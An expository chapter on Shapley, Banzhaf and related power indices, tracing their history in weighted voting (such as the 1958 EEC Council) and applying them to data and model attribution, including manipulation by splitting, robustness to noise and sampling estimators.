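Researchers argued about the Shapley and Banzhaf values for decades before anyone applied them to machine learning, because both values also measure the power of voters. In a weighted voting game, each player i has a weight w_i, usually its number of votes, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota q:

$$v(S) = 1 \ \text{ if } \sum_{i \in S} w_i \ge q, \qquad v(S) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

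The standard notation, [q; w₁, …, wₙ], lists the quota first and then each player's weight. The passage game is the weighted voting game [3; 2, 1, 1], where C has weight 2 and each biography has weight 1.

A player is critical for a coalition if its arrival turns the coalition from losing to winning. Every marginal contribution in a voting game is 0 or 1, so a player's raw Banzhaf score is the proportion of coalitions of the other players for which it is critical. Its Shapley value, which writers on voting call the Shapley–Shubik index, is the proportion of arrival orders in which it is critical. These writers usually use "the Banzhaf index" to mean the normalized version of the Banzhaf score.

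### A member state with a vote and no power

From 1958 to 1972, the main voting rule in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], where 12 is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) points out that Luxembourg could never change a result. Its vote would have mattered only if the other countries in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because they all had an even number of votes.

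If we leave out Luxembourg, France is critical for five of the 16 coalitions of the other four countries. These are Germany and Italy alone, Germany and Italy with either Belgium or the Netherlands, and both small countries with either Germany or Italy. France's raw Banzhaf score is therefore 5/16. Belgium is critical only for the three coalitions made up of two large countries and the Netherlands, so its score is 3/16. The Shapley–Shubik index weights each coalition of two other countries by 2!2!/5! = 1/30 and each coalition of three by 3!1!/5! = 1/20. France gets 1/30 + 4/20 = 7/30, and Belgium gets 3/20.

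| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Raw Banzhaf | Normalized Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 5/16 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 3/16 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The quota causes the gap between votes and power. If a coalition's value were its share of the votes, Luxembourg would add 1/17 to every coalition it joined, and every semivalue would give it 1/17.

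New members normally dilute the power of old ones, but Luxembourg gained power when the Community expanded in 1973 and 1981, and again when its successor, the European Union, expanded in 1995. Felsenthal and Machover attribute this mostly to blunders in allocating the votes. Under the 1981 rule, Luxembourg had two votes while Denmark and Ireland had three each, yet all three countries had the same power.

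### Influence over a result and a share of a prize

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first systematic measure of voting power in 1946, soon after the founding of the United Nations. He began with how often a voter is on the winning side. If all six Council members decide by tossing fair coins, France agrees with the result in 42 of the 64 possible votes. Luxembourg agrees in 32 of them, purely by luck. Penrose removed the luck, and in the form he settled on in 1952 his measure is

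$$\psi_i = 2r_i - 1,$$

where r_i is the probability that the result goes voter i's way. This gives France 5/16 and Luxembourg 0, and it always equals the raw Banzhaf score.

Few people noticed Penrose's work. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently developed Penrose's approach in 1965, when US courts were deciding what it meant for citizens' votes to have equal worth. Banzhaf counted the voting combinations in which each legislator could change the result and compared legislators by the ratio of their counts. Later authors rescaled the counts to add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this history and argue that it led researchers to treat the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices as rival measures of the same quantity.

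In their view, which they first set out in 1998 with William Zwicker, the indices measure different things. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence, a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik measured a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. Influence makes sense even under a secret ballot, because it does not depend on deals between voters. Sharing a prize requires binding agreements, which nobody can enforce if votes are secret. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes have no prize to divide, since a new law affects everyone whichever way they voted.

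Model attribution includes both dividing a prize and measuring influence. A platform divides a prize when it splits a fixed payment among publishers, while an auditor measures influence by asking how often a page changes an answer.

The distinction between raw and normalized Banzhaf scores matters most when someone compares scores across different games. Suppose a model gives an answer whenever at least three pages support it, and its context contains three supporting pages and one irrelevant page. Each supporting page has a raw score of 1/4 and a normalized score of 1/3. If a fourth supporting page replaces the irrelevant one, each page's raw score rises to 3/8 while its normalized score falls to 1/4. Each page has more influence because it now matters whenever exactly two of the other three are present, but it has a smaller share of the total. Its Shapley score also falls from 1/3 to 1/4.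 An auditor who wants to know whether a page's influence grew between two versions of a context therefore needs the raw Banzhaf scores.

Coleman also divided influence into the power to prevent a result and the power to bring it about. The power to prevent is the probability that a voter is critical when a proposal passes, and the power to bring about is that probability when a proposal fails. For France in 1958 these are 5/7 and 1/5, and Penrose's 5/16 is their harmonic mean. France could usually block a proposal that had enough votes to pass, but could seldom make a failing one pass. An auditor could use the same two measures to find how often removing a page stops a harmful answer and how often adding the page produces one.

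Felsenthal and Machover favor the influence measure and doubt that there is a consistent way to define power as a share of a prize. Part of their evidence is a study of large companies with a few major shareholders and many tiny ones. They report that Banzhaf scores in that study matched expert judgments of the major shareholders' power much better than Shapley–Shubik scores did. Their objection to treating power as a share of a prize is weaker when the parties have agreed to divide a real payment by rule.

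### Two assumptions about correlated votes

Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence, under a different assumption about how people vote. The Banzhaf value corresponds to independence, where each voter tosses a separate fair coin. The Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to what Straffin called homogeneity, where every voter votes yes with the same probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Sharing p makes the votes correlated, so any two voters agree two-thirds of the time instead of half.

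For a given p, the probabilities that France and Belgium are critical in the 1958 Council are

$$f_{\text{France}}(p) = p^2(1-p)^2 + 4p^3(1-p), \qquad f_{\text{Belgium}}(p) = 3p^3(1-p).$$

Setting p = 1/2 gives the raw Banzhaf scores, 5/16 and 3/16. Averaging over all p gives the Shapley–Shubik scores, 7/30 and 3/20. Belgium does relatively better under Shapley–Shubik because it is critical only when three other countries vote yes, which happens more often when p is high. Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity treats voters as clones, so an index based on it no longer measures the power that comes from the voting rule alone.

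When the players are training examples or passages, a "yes" vote means that the experimenter keeps the item, and a "no" vote means that the experimenter removes it. Suppose there are 100 passages and we want to value one of them. Under independence, about 95% of coalitions contain between 40 and 59 of the other 99 passages. Under homogeneity, every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so only 20% of coalitions fall in that range. The Banzhaf value therefore describes a passage's effect in a context of roughly half the normal size, while the Shapley value also gives weight to nearly empty and nearly complete contexts.

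Homogeneity is a reasonable model when a common cause changes how much material is available, as when a search tool returns five pages for one query and 50 for another. Independence suits sources that come and go separately. In many cases, though, sources are correlated within groups. If a publisher blocks a web crawler, for example, all its pages disappear together. The Owen value is one rule designed for such groups. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the Shapley value applied in two stages, first between groups and then within them. It scores a page using only coalitions that contain either all or none of the pages from each of the other publishers.

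Felsenthal and Machover defend ignoring how countries actually vote, because the designers of a constitution want to know how much power the rules themselves provide. An auditor often has a different purpose. If some pages tend to appear together in search logs, a score that ignores this pattern describes contexts the model may never receive.

### Splitting, merging and annexation

Weighted voting is also where researchers have worked out most precisely what players can gain by changing their identities. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) starts with three players of weight 2, one of whom splits into two players of weight 1. The table gives that player's combined score before and after the split, with the raw Banzhaf scores added for comparison.

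| Quota | Shapley–Shubik | Normalized Banzhaf | Raw Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/3 → 1/6 | 1/3 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

With a quota of 6, every player is necessary both before and after the split, so the manipulator goes from one of three equal shares to two of four. With a quota of 5, a coalition can win without one of the new half-size players, so either half can replace the other, which reduces their power. The manipulator's total raw Banzhaf value never changes, because 2-efficiency means that the values of the two halves add up to the value of the original player.

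Splitting a player in two can also raise its power under one normalized index and lower it under the other. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the first player has 2/5 of the power under Shapley–Shubik and 5/17 under normalized Banzhaf. If it splits into two players of weight 1, all six players are equal and the two together have 1/3 under either index, which is a loss under Shapley–Shubik and a gain under normalized Banzhaf.

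Aziz and colleagues prove limits on the effect of any two-way split. If player i in a game of n players becomes i′ and i″, then

$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\varphi_i \;\le\; \varphi_{i'} + \varphi_{i''} \;\le\; \frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varphi_i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\,\beta_i \;\le\; \beta_{i'} + \beta_{i''} \;\le\; 2\beta_i,$$

where φ is the Shapley–Shubik index and β is the normalized Banzhaf index. A split can therefore never double a Shapley–Shubik score, but it can destroy most of it. The proof of the lower limit compares arrival orders. Take any order in which i was critical and put the two identities in i's place, one directly after the other. One of them must be critical, whichever comes first. Each old order thus produces at least two new ones, while the total number of orders grows from n! to (n + 1)!, which gives the factor 2/(n + 1).

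The Banzhaf losses come entirely from rescaling. Following one of Aziz and colleagues' constructions, suppose 99 players have one vote each, one player has 200, and the quota is 150. The large player decides everything and scores 1 under every index. If it splits into two players with 100 votes each, their raw Banzhaf scores are 1/2 each and still add up to 1, but their combined normalized Banzhaf score is only about 0.2. Their combined Shapley–Shubik score is about 0.5. The normalized Banzhaf total falls because the 99 small players, who had no power before the split, can now decide the result when the two large players are on opposite sides.

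Rescaling also explains a paradox about annexation, in which one player takes over another's votes. Annexation never lowers a player's Shapley–Shubik index, but it can lower the normalized Banzhaf index. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], when the largest player annexes a player with one vote, its normalized index falls from 33/69 (0.478) to 17/36 (0.472), even though its raw score rises from 33/64 to 34/64.

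In the second paradox, which Aziz and colleagues call the annexation non-monotonicity paradox, a player can gain more by annexing a smaller player than by annexing a larger one. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the first player's normalized Banzhaf score is 8/20, or 0.40, if it annexes the other player with three votes, and 7/17, or 0.41, if it annexes the player with two. The raw scores are 8/16 and 7/16, so annexing the larger player gives the higher raw score, as expected. Raw Banzhaf scores cannot produce either paradox in a voting game, because the merged player's score is the sum of the two players' scores, neither of which is negative, and a player with more votes never has a lower score than one with fewer.

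Raw scores have a weakness when three or more players merge, because the bloc can score less than its members' combined total. In the 1958 Council, the raw scores of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 13/16. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three always voted together, their bloc would score only 12/16. Merging in two steps shows why. France and Germany first combine their 5/16 each into 10/16, but this reduces Belgium's score from 3/16 to 2/16 before Belgium joins. Splitting into three can also raise a total. A lone player with three votes and a quota of 2 scores 1. If it splits into three players with one vote each, any two of them can win, so each scores 1/2 and their total is 3/2.

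### Why hard problems may still be easy to exploit

Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a beneficial split exists is NP-hard for both the Shapley–Shubik and the normalized Banzhaf index, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. Rey and Rothe (2018), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, strengthened this for the Shapley–Shubik index and the raw Banzhaf value by showing that the problem is PP-complete. The class PP contains NP, and researchers believe it is far larger. For Shapley–Shubik, the result holds for splits into any fixed number of identities, starting at two. For raw Banzhaf it starts at three, because a two-way split never changes the total. The corresponding problem for merging is also PP-complete under both measures. Rey and Rothe leave the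 normalized Banzhaf index open.

The difficulty comes from counting. In one of Rey and Rothe's constructions, three players with one vote each consider merging in a game where the other weights encode a list of whole numbers with sum α. The merger changes their combined raw Banzhaf score by

$$\frac{Y - X}{2^{\,n+3}},$$

where n is the length of the list, Y is the number of its subsets that add up to α/2 − 2, and X is the number that add up to α/2 − 1. Knowing whether the merger pays means knowing which of these two counts is larger, and the counts can be enormous.

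These theorems describe how much harder the worst cases get as games grow. A game with 20 players has about a million coalitions, which a computer can check one by one when each check is a simple addition. In larger games with small whole-number weights, dynamic programming computes the indices exactly without listing the coalitions. Random sampling gives good estimates in the remaining cases. A manipulator needs only a split that increases their power, even if it is not the best one.

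Aziz and colleagues tested this on random games with 5 to 24 players and weights averaging 200. In each game, a simple program tried every way of dividing one player's weight into two whole numbers. It found a profitable split in more than 95.5% of games under Shapley–Shubik and more than 92.5% under normalized Banzhaf. Most of the splits it tried were harmful, so a player who split at random would usually lose power. The test counted any gain above about 0.002, so it shows that profitable splits are common, but not that they are large.

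Everyone can see the weights and quota of a voting body, but a contributor trying to manipulate model attribution may not know the value function and may have to pay for a training run to measure a single coalition. This obstacle disappears if the contributor can query the model cheaply, as is often possible with context passages.

### Indices based on minimal winning coalitions

Two less common indices use only minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. The Holler–Packel index counts how many of these coalitions include a given player. The Deegan–Packel index divides one point equally among each coalition's members, so smaller coalitions give their members more. Both indices are often rescaled so that the players' scores add up to 1.

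The 1958 Council has four minimal winning coalitions. One is the three large countries, and each of the others is two large countries with Belgium and the Netherlands. France and Belgium each belong to three of the four, so the Holler–Packel index gives them equal power, although France has twice as many votes and is critical more often. The Deegan–Packel index gives France 5/6 of a point and Belgium 3/4. Felsenthal and Machover reject both indices as measures of voting power, partly because nobody has given a good reason to treat all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely.

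*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the indices to explain classifiers by turning feature attribution into a voting game. A coalition is a set of features fixed at their actual values, and it wins if those values guarantee the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. Logicians call the minimal winning coalitions abductive explanations.

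*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a high credit score, or has a large bank balance. For an applicant who meets all these conditions, the minimal winning coalitions are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Holler–Packel gives credit score and age one point each. Deegan–Packel gives credit score twice as much as age, the Banzhaf value three times as much, and the Shapley value five times as much. The equal Holler–Packel scores don't show that credit score guarantees approval by itself while age does so only in combination with purpose, which an applicant would want to know.

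*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) shows the same loss of detail on real data. For one person's record in an income dataset, the Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf, Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel indices all rank education first. But Holler–Packel gives the same score to occupation, employment type, relationship and weekly hours, although their Banzhaf counts range from 16 to 112.

Biradar and colleagues also tested whether these indices could expose classifiers built to hide their use of race. The classifiers relied on race for realistic inputs and on harmless features for the unusual inputs that common explanation tools generate. In the experiment on data about criminal defendants, SHAP, a popular tool based on the Shapley value, ranked race first for 41.6% of people. Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel did so for about 87%. The two sets of scores used different value functions,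 so the experiment does not show that the Shapley value itself caused SHAP's lower rate. The logic-based method analyzes the model's structure instead of a sample of its outputs, which makes it harder to fool but impractical for most large models.

### What carries over to model attribution

In a voting game, every coalition either wins or loses, and adding a member never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Naudot and colleagues note that neither condition generally holds when researchers explain models. Accuracy and answer probabilities take many values, and adding a bad training example or a misleading passage can lower them.

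Penrose's interpretation still holds after both changes when v(S) is the probability that a model gives a certain answer. If a fair coin decides whether each passage is present, a passage's raw Banzhaf score is still 2r − 1, where r is now the probability that either the passage is present and the answer appears, or the passage is absent and the answer doesn't appear. But the raw score can no longer be read as the probability that the passage is critical. In the game where the output needs an odd number of passages, each passage changes the result of every coalition it joins, yet all the raw scores are 0. These scores also can't be normalized, because they add up to 0.

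If extra members can do harm, a set that contains a winning coalition may itself lose, so the minimal winning coalitions also no longer determine which sets win. Létoffé and colleagues' value function avoids this problem because fixing more features can never undo a guarantee.

The limits on splitting also hold for graded values, as long as adding a player never lowers the value. Such a value function is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, one for each level the value can reach. Aziz and colleagues' argument about arrival orders works in each of these games, and the Shapley value is linear, so the same limits apply to the sum. The upper limit of 2 for normalized Banzhaf scores also holds, because a two-way split leaves the player's raw total unchanged and can at most halve the other players' raw scores.

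Once players can do harm, the Shapley limits fail. Suppose a model answers a question about a date correctly whenever it has page J. Another contributor's page contains instructions to add a day to every date and then subtract a day, so it has no effect and its Shapley score is 0. If the contributor registers the two instructions as separate pages, the model is correct only when it has J and either both instructions or neither. The Shapley value now gives J 2/3 and each instruction 1/6, so the contributor's share of the credit rises from zero to a third. Each instruction's raw Banzhaf score is 0, so their total still equals the original page's score, as 2-efficiency requires, although J's raw score falls from 1 to 1/2.

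## Theorems on noise and sampling error

The rules of a voting body determine the value of every coalition exactly. When the players are training examples or passages, a researcher gets only noisy measurements of v(S), and usually for a tiny fraction of the coalitions. This raises the questions of how much measurement error it takes to change a ranking of players and how many evaluations the scores require. In Wang and Jia's theorems, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most error and needs the fewest evaluations. Later work has qualified its advantage in robustness to error and removed most of its advantage in the number of evaluations.

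### Why measurements of v(S) vary

Training runs on the same coalition differ because a neural network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order. A language model that samples its words can answer well in one run and badly in the next from the same passages, and a second model that grades the answers can add more variation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid the randomness from sampling and grading by scoring the probability of a fixed response.

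Researchers can define v(S) as the average over all possible training runs, but estimating that average precisely can take many runs. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, and the leave-one-out scores of two training examples differ by 0.05 points. A researcher would have to train 3,200 models without the first example and another 3,200 without the second for this difference to be twice its standard error.

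Wang and Jia therefore asked which semivalue best preserves the ranking when a noisy v̂(S) replaces v(S). They made no assumption about the noise distribution because it is hard to derive even in trivial cases. In their example, a regression line with a single slope is trained by gradient descent from a random starting point, and its test error follows a generalized chi-squared distribution, whose density has no workable formula.

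### The distance to a tie

A value function for n players is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 2ⁿ-dimensional space. Under any given semivalue, the value functions that give players i and j equal scores form a hyperplane in this space. Noise moves the point, and the ranking of i and j reverses when the point crosses the hyperplane.

To find the distance to the plane, let p(s) be the weight that the semivalue gives to each coalition of s other players. Subtracting one score from the other gives

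$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} c(|S|)\,\bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \bigr), \qquad c(s) = p(s) + p(s+1).$$

Coalitions that contain both players or neither cancel out. The distance from a point to a plane is the value of the plane's equation at that point, divided by the length of its list of coefficients:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|\phi_i - \phi_j|}{\sqrt{\,2 \sum_{S} c(|S|)^2\,}}.$$

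If two players are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse their order under any rule, so a fair comparison has to leave such pairs out. Wang and Jia call i and j τ-distinguishable if i beats j by at least τ at every coalition size. That is, for each s from 0 to n − 2, the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all S with s members is at least τ. (Here τ is a gap in value, not the bias of a coin.) The safety margin of a semivalue is the shortest distance to a tie among all value functions and all pairs that meet this condition. The published margins are

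$$\text{leave-one-out: } \tau, \qquad \text{Shapley: } \tau\,\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2} \binom{n-2}{s}^{-1}}}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \tau\,2^{\,n/2-1},$$

and the Banzhaf margin is the largest of any semivalue. With ten players, the three margins are τ, 5.8τ and 16τ. With twenty, they are τ, 13τ and 512τ.

In the proof, the coefficients c(|S|) always add up to 1, so when i beats j by exactly τ at every size, their scores differ by exactly τ under every semivalue. Semivalues then differ only in the denominator. A list of numbers with a fixed sum has the smallest sum of squares when the numbers are all equal. The Banzhaf value has equal weights and therefore equal coefficients, so its denominator is the smallest.

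The published formulas leave out the factor of 2 under the square root, so the true distances are smaller by a factor of √2. For example, leave-one-out compares the value of the full set without j to the value of the full set without i. Noise can close a gap of τ between them by moving each value by τ/2, which is a distance of τ/√2. The correction is the same for every semivalue, so the ratios between the margins don't change.

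Wang and Jia note that other weights can match the Banzhaf margin, because only the sums p(s) + p(s + 1) have to be equal, and they are also equal for weights that alternate between odd and even sizes. Their definition of a semivalue omits the consistency axiom. If that axiom is added and there are at least four players, equal sums force the distribution μ to have mean 1/2 and variance 0, so only the Banzhaf value remains. With three players, Shapley and Banzhaf have the same margin. In the passage game, C's value exceeds A's by exactly 1/2 under both.

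### How much error this allows

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially because the distance adds up errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions, not because each measurement can contain a larger error. To reverse a Banzhaf ranking at the margin, noise must lower the value of every coalition that contains i but not j by τ/2, and raise the value of every coalition that contains j but not i by τ/2. These make up half of all coalitions, so the root-mean-square error over all coalitions is about 0.35τ. (The uncorrected formula gives τ/2.) This tolerance is the same for any number of players. For the Shapley value, it is 0.13τ with ten players and shrinks towards zero as players are added, because errors in the few very small and very large coalitions that carry most of the weight are enough to reverse the ranking. Leave-one-out fails after errors of τ/2 in two coalitions.

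If each coalition's value has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, dividing the corrected margin by σ gives the number of standard deviations between the two players' scores. For ten players and σ = τ, this number is 0.7 for leave-one-out, 4.1 for Shapley and 11.3 for Banzhaf.

These figures all assume that every coalition has been evaluated, which is infeasible with a thousand training examples. Coalitions must then be sampled, and the error depends on the sampling method as well as the semivalue. Wang and Jia acknowledge this and present the margin as a property of the exact scores. In their measurements on trained networks, which necessarily combine noise and sampling error, the semivalues rank in a broadly similar order.

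### When the guarantee does not apply

Requiring a gap of τ at every coalition size is a strict condition. C and A in the passage game do not meet it, since neither produces the output alone. Leave-one-out is the most robust of the three rules for this pair, with a distance to a tie of 0.71. The distance is only 0.5 under both Banzhaf and Shapley, because these rules also count the comparison between C alone and A alone, which adds noise but no difference.

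In general, the distance to a tie is largest when the coefficients c(s) are proportional to the average gap at each size. Equal coefficients are best when the gap is the same at all sizes, or when nothing is known about it. If two training examples differ mainly when the model has little other data, a rule that favors small coalitions will separate them better. This is common, since one example often has a negligible effect once the model has plenty of others, as Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*. The smallest gap at any size sets τ, so the guaranteed margin for such a pair is close to zero under every rule.

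A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. *BANGS* (2024), a method for choosing the nodes of a graph on which a classifier should train itself, uses a Banzhaf value restricted to coalitions below a chosen size k, and it needs a gap of τ only at those sizes. The price is a smaller margin,

$$\tau \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} \binom{n-2}{m-1}}.$$

With ten players and k = 4 this is about 6τ, compared with 16τ for the full Banzhaf value on the same scale.

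The safety margin also concerns only the order of the scores. For their sizes, Wang and Jia prove that, among semivalues, the Banzhaf value has the smallest worst-case change in the score vector for a given change in v. If the root-mean-square error in v is r, the score vector changes by at most 2r in Euclidean distance. But Banzhaf scores can be very small, so a small absolute error may still be a large relative one.

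The Banzhaf value has the larger safety margin, but it can produce much less reliable payments than the Shapley value. Suppose ten passages are all necessary for an answer, their owners share $100, and each of the 1,024 coalition values has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each Shapley score is 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.002, so each owner receives $10, give or take 20 cents. Each raw Banzhaf score is 1/512, or about 0.002, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006. After rescaling, each owner receives $10, give or take $3.

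The margin protects against the worst error of a given size, whatever causes it. Wang and Jia justify this worst-case approach by citing software bugs, hardware faults and attacks, but they concede that it may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. The margin does not protect against larger errors, which someone can easily produce by deliberately changing the value function. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) found Banzhaf rankings the most stable of three semivalues under such changes, while *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found them no better than Shapley rankings under some.

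### Using every evaluation for every player

The direct way to estimate a player's Banzhaf score is to average its marginal contributions to random coalitions. Each contribution takes two evaluations, which are used only for that player's score. If the players are 1,000 training examples and each evaluation is a training run, sampling 100 contributions per example takes 200,000 runs.

Wang and Jia's maximum-sample-reuse estimator uses each run for all the players at once:

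1. Toss a fair coin for each player to decide whether it joins the coalition S, and evaluate v(S).
2. Repeat this m times.
3. For each player, average the values of the sampled coalitions that contain it, and separately average the values of those that do not.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{S \ni i} v(S) \;-\; \frac{1}{m - m_i} \sum_{S \not\ni i} v(S),$$

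where the sums run over the sampled coalitions and m_i is the number that contain player i. The method works because the coin tosses are independent. Whether i is present says nothing about who else is, so on average the two groups have the same mix of other players.

If the draws in the passage game included each of the eight coalitions once, the four with C would have values 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the four without C would all have value 0, so C's estimate would be 3/4. The coalitions with A would average 1/2 and those without A would average 1/4, so A's estimate would be 1/4. Both estimates match the exact scores, and the same eight evaluations can be used to estimate the scores of all three passages.

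Wang and Jia compare how many evaluations the two methods need to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, their bounds are as follows.

| Error to control | Separate pairs for each player | Maximum sample reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole error list | (n²/ε²) log(n/δ) | (n/ε²) log(n/δ) |
| Largest error in any one score | (n/ε²) log(n/δ) | (1/ε²) log(n/δ) |

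The last entry means that the number of training runs barely grows with the number of training examples. Every method needs at least about 1/ε runs. Wang and Jia prove this lower bound with a game in which one player has influence only in a randomly chosen fraction 2ε of the coalitions. An estimator that evaluates none of these coalitions can't distinguish this player from one with no influence.

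Noise in v does not change how these bounds grow. If the measured value function has a root-mean-square error of r, this can add up to 2r to the error in each estimated score. More samples cannot remove this added error if it is systematic, but random errors that are redrawn with each measurement average out along with the sampling error.

These are worst-case bounds, and in some games separate pairs do better. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains that the error from separate pairs depends on the size of the marginal contributions, while the error from sample reuse depends on the size of v(S), which is usually much larger. For example, if 1,000 players each add exactly 0.001 to every coalition they join, one pair per player, or 2,000 evaluations, gives every score exactly. With sample reuse, each estimate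 still has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 after 2,000 evaluations, because the sampled coalitions with the player and those without it differ by chance in how many other players they contain.

### Which rules allow this estimator

Wang and Jia also argue that the simple form of the estimator, one average minus another, works only for the Banzhaf value. For it to work for another semivalue, random coalitions would have to be drawn so that each coalition S has probability p(|S|) among draws without player i, and probability p(|S| − 1) among draws with i.

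Now take a coalition of size k that contains j but not i, and let x and y be the probabilities that i and j are absent from a draw. One can calculate the probability of drawing this coalition from i's absence or from j's presence, and the answers must agree. A coalition of the same size that contains i but not j gives a second equation:

$$p(k)\,x = p(k-1)\,(1-y), \qquad p(k)\,y = p(k-1)\,(1-x).$$

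If x and y differ, subtracting the equations gives p(k) = p(k − 1), so all the weights are equal and the rule is the Banzhaf value. If x = y, each weight p(k) is (1 − x)/x times the previous weight p(k − 1). This pattern holds for every weighted Banzhaf value but not for the Shapley value. Wang and Jia set the case x = y aside because the Banzhaf value was the only data valuation method they knew of that used such weights.

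Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, extended this estimator to weighted Banzhaf values. They include each player in a sampled coalition independently with probability t instead of 1/2, then subtract the averages as before. They proved the same bound of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) for any fixed t strictly between 0 and 1. So an estimator of this form exists for the weighted Banzhaf values and for no other semivalue.

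### How estimators for other rules caught up

The proof rules out a plain difference of averages, but not the reuse of samples. One can draw coalitions from almost any distribution and correct for it by multiplying each v(S) by a factor. If a fair coin decides whether each player joins, some of these factors are very large for the Shapley value. With 24 players, a coalition with one member receives a factor of 2²⁴/24, or about 700,000, in that member's score, so a single draw of it can dominate the estimate. The Banzhaf value needs a factor of only 2 under the same sampling.

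Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoid large factors by keeping separate averages for each coalition size. They draw a size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), which favors very small and very large coalitions, then draw a random coalition of that size and evaluate it once. The result updates one average per player, either for coalitions of size s that include the player or for those that don't. After sampling, they combine the averages using the weights of whichever semivalue they want. The same evaluations can therefore produce Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley scores, so an auditor can check whether the choice of rule matters.

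For fixed ε and δ, this reduced the number of evaluations for the Shapley value from order n(log n)² to order n log n, the rate Wang and Jia had proved for Banzhaf. The shared sample is less efficient for weighted Banzhaf values, with a bound of order n^{3/2} log n, but choosing the size probabilities for one specific value brings the bound back to order n log n.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, removed the remaining logarithm of n. Earlier proofs bounded each player's error separately and then added up the n chances of failure. Treating the errors as one vector makes this step unnecessary, and the bound becomes

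$$\frac{4\,n\,D\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where C is the largest possible size of v(S) and D is a constant that depends on the semivalue. Their method also needs memory for only about n numbers, while the separate averages by size take about n². For large n, D works out at 4 for the Banzhaf value and approaches π², or about 9.9, for the Shapley value. The cost advantage in these bounds, once a matter of how fast the cost grows with n, is now a constant factor of about 2.5.

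The constant describes the worst case, and estimators that use the structure of v can have much lower error. For both Shapley and Banzhaf, Li, Yu and Low prove that evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement reduces the expected squared error whenever the product of the two values is positive on average. This always holds for accuracies, because they cannot be negative. As it samples, their algorithm also learns the part of v that has no effect on the scores and subtracts it.

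Witter and colleagues go further by fitting a simple model f to the sampled values. They calculate the scores of f exactly, use sample reuse to estimate the scores of the remainder v − f, and add the two, which they can do because the scores are linear in the game. The error then depends on how badly f fits v rather than on the size of v. To avoid bias, they fit f on 90% of the samples, correct it with the other 10%, and rotate which samples are used for each step. In the game where each of 1,000 players adds 0.001, a linear f would fit perfectly and leave no error.

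This was tested on feature attribution with 40 evaluations per feature. The table gives the average squared error relative to the true scores on datasets with at least 30 features.

| Estimator | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Yu (2024) | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Sample reuse with a linear f | 0.00032 | 0.00015 |
| Sample reuse with decision trees as f | 0.00009 | 0.00006 |

The choice of estimator matters hundreds of times more here than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf. The results for trees may overstate how well the method works, because the models under study were random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The linear version had no such advantage and still reduced the error by a factor of more than 180.

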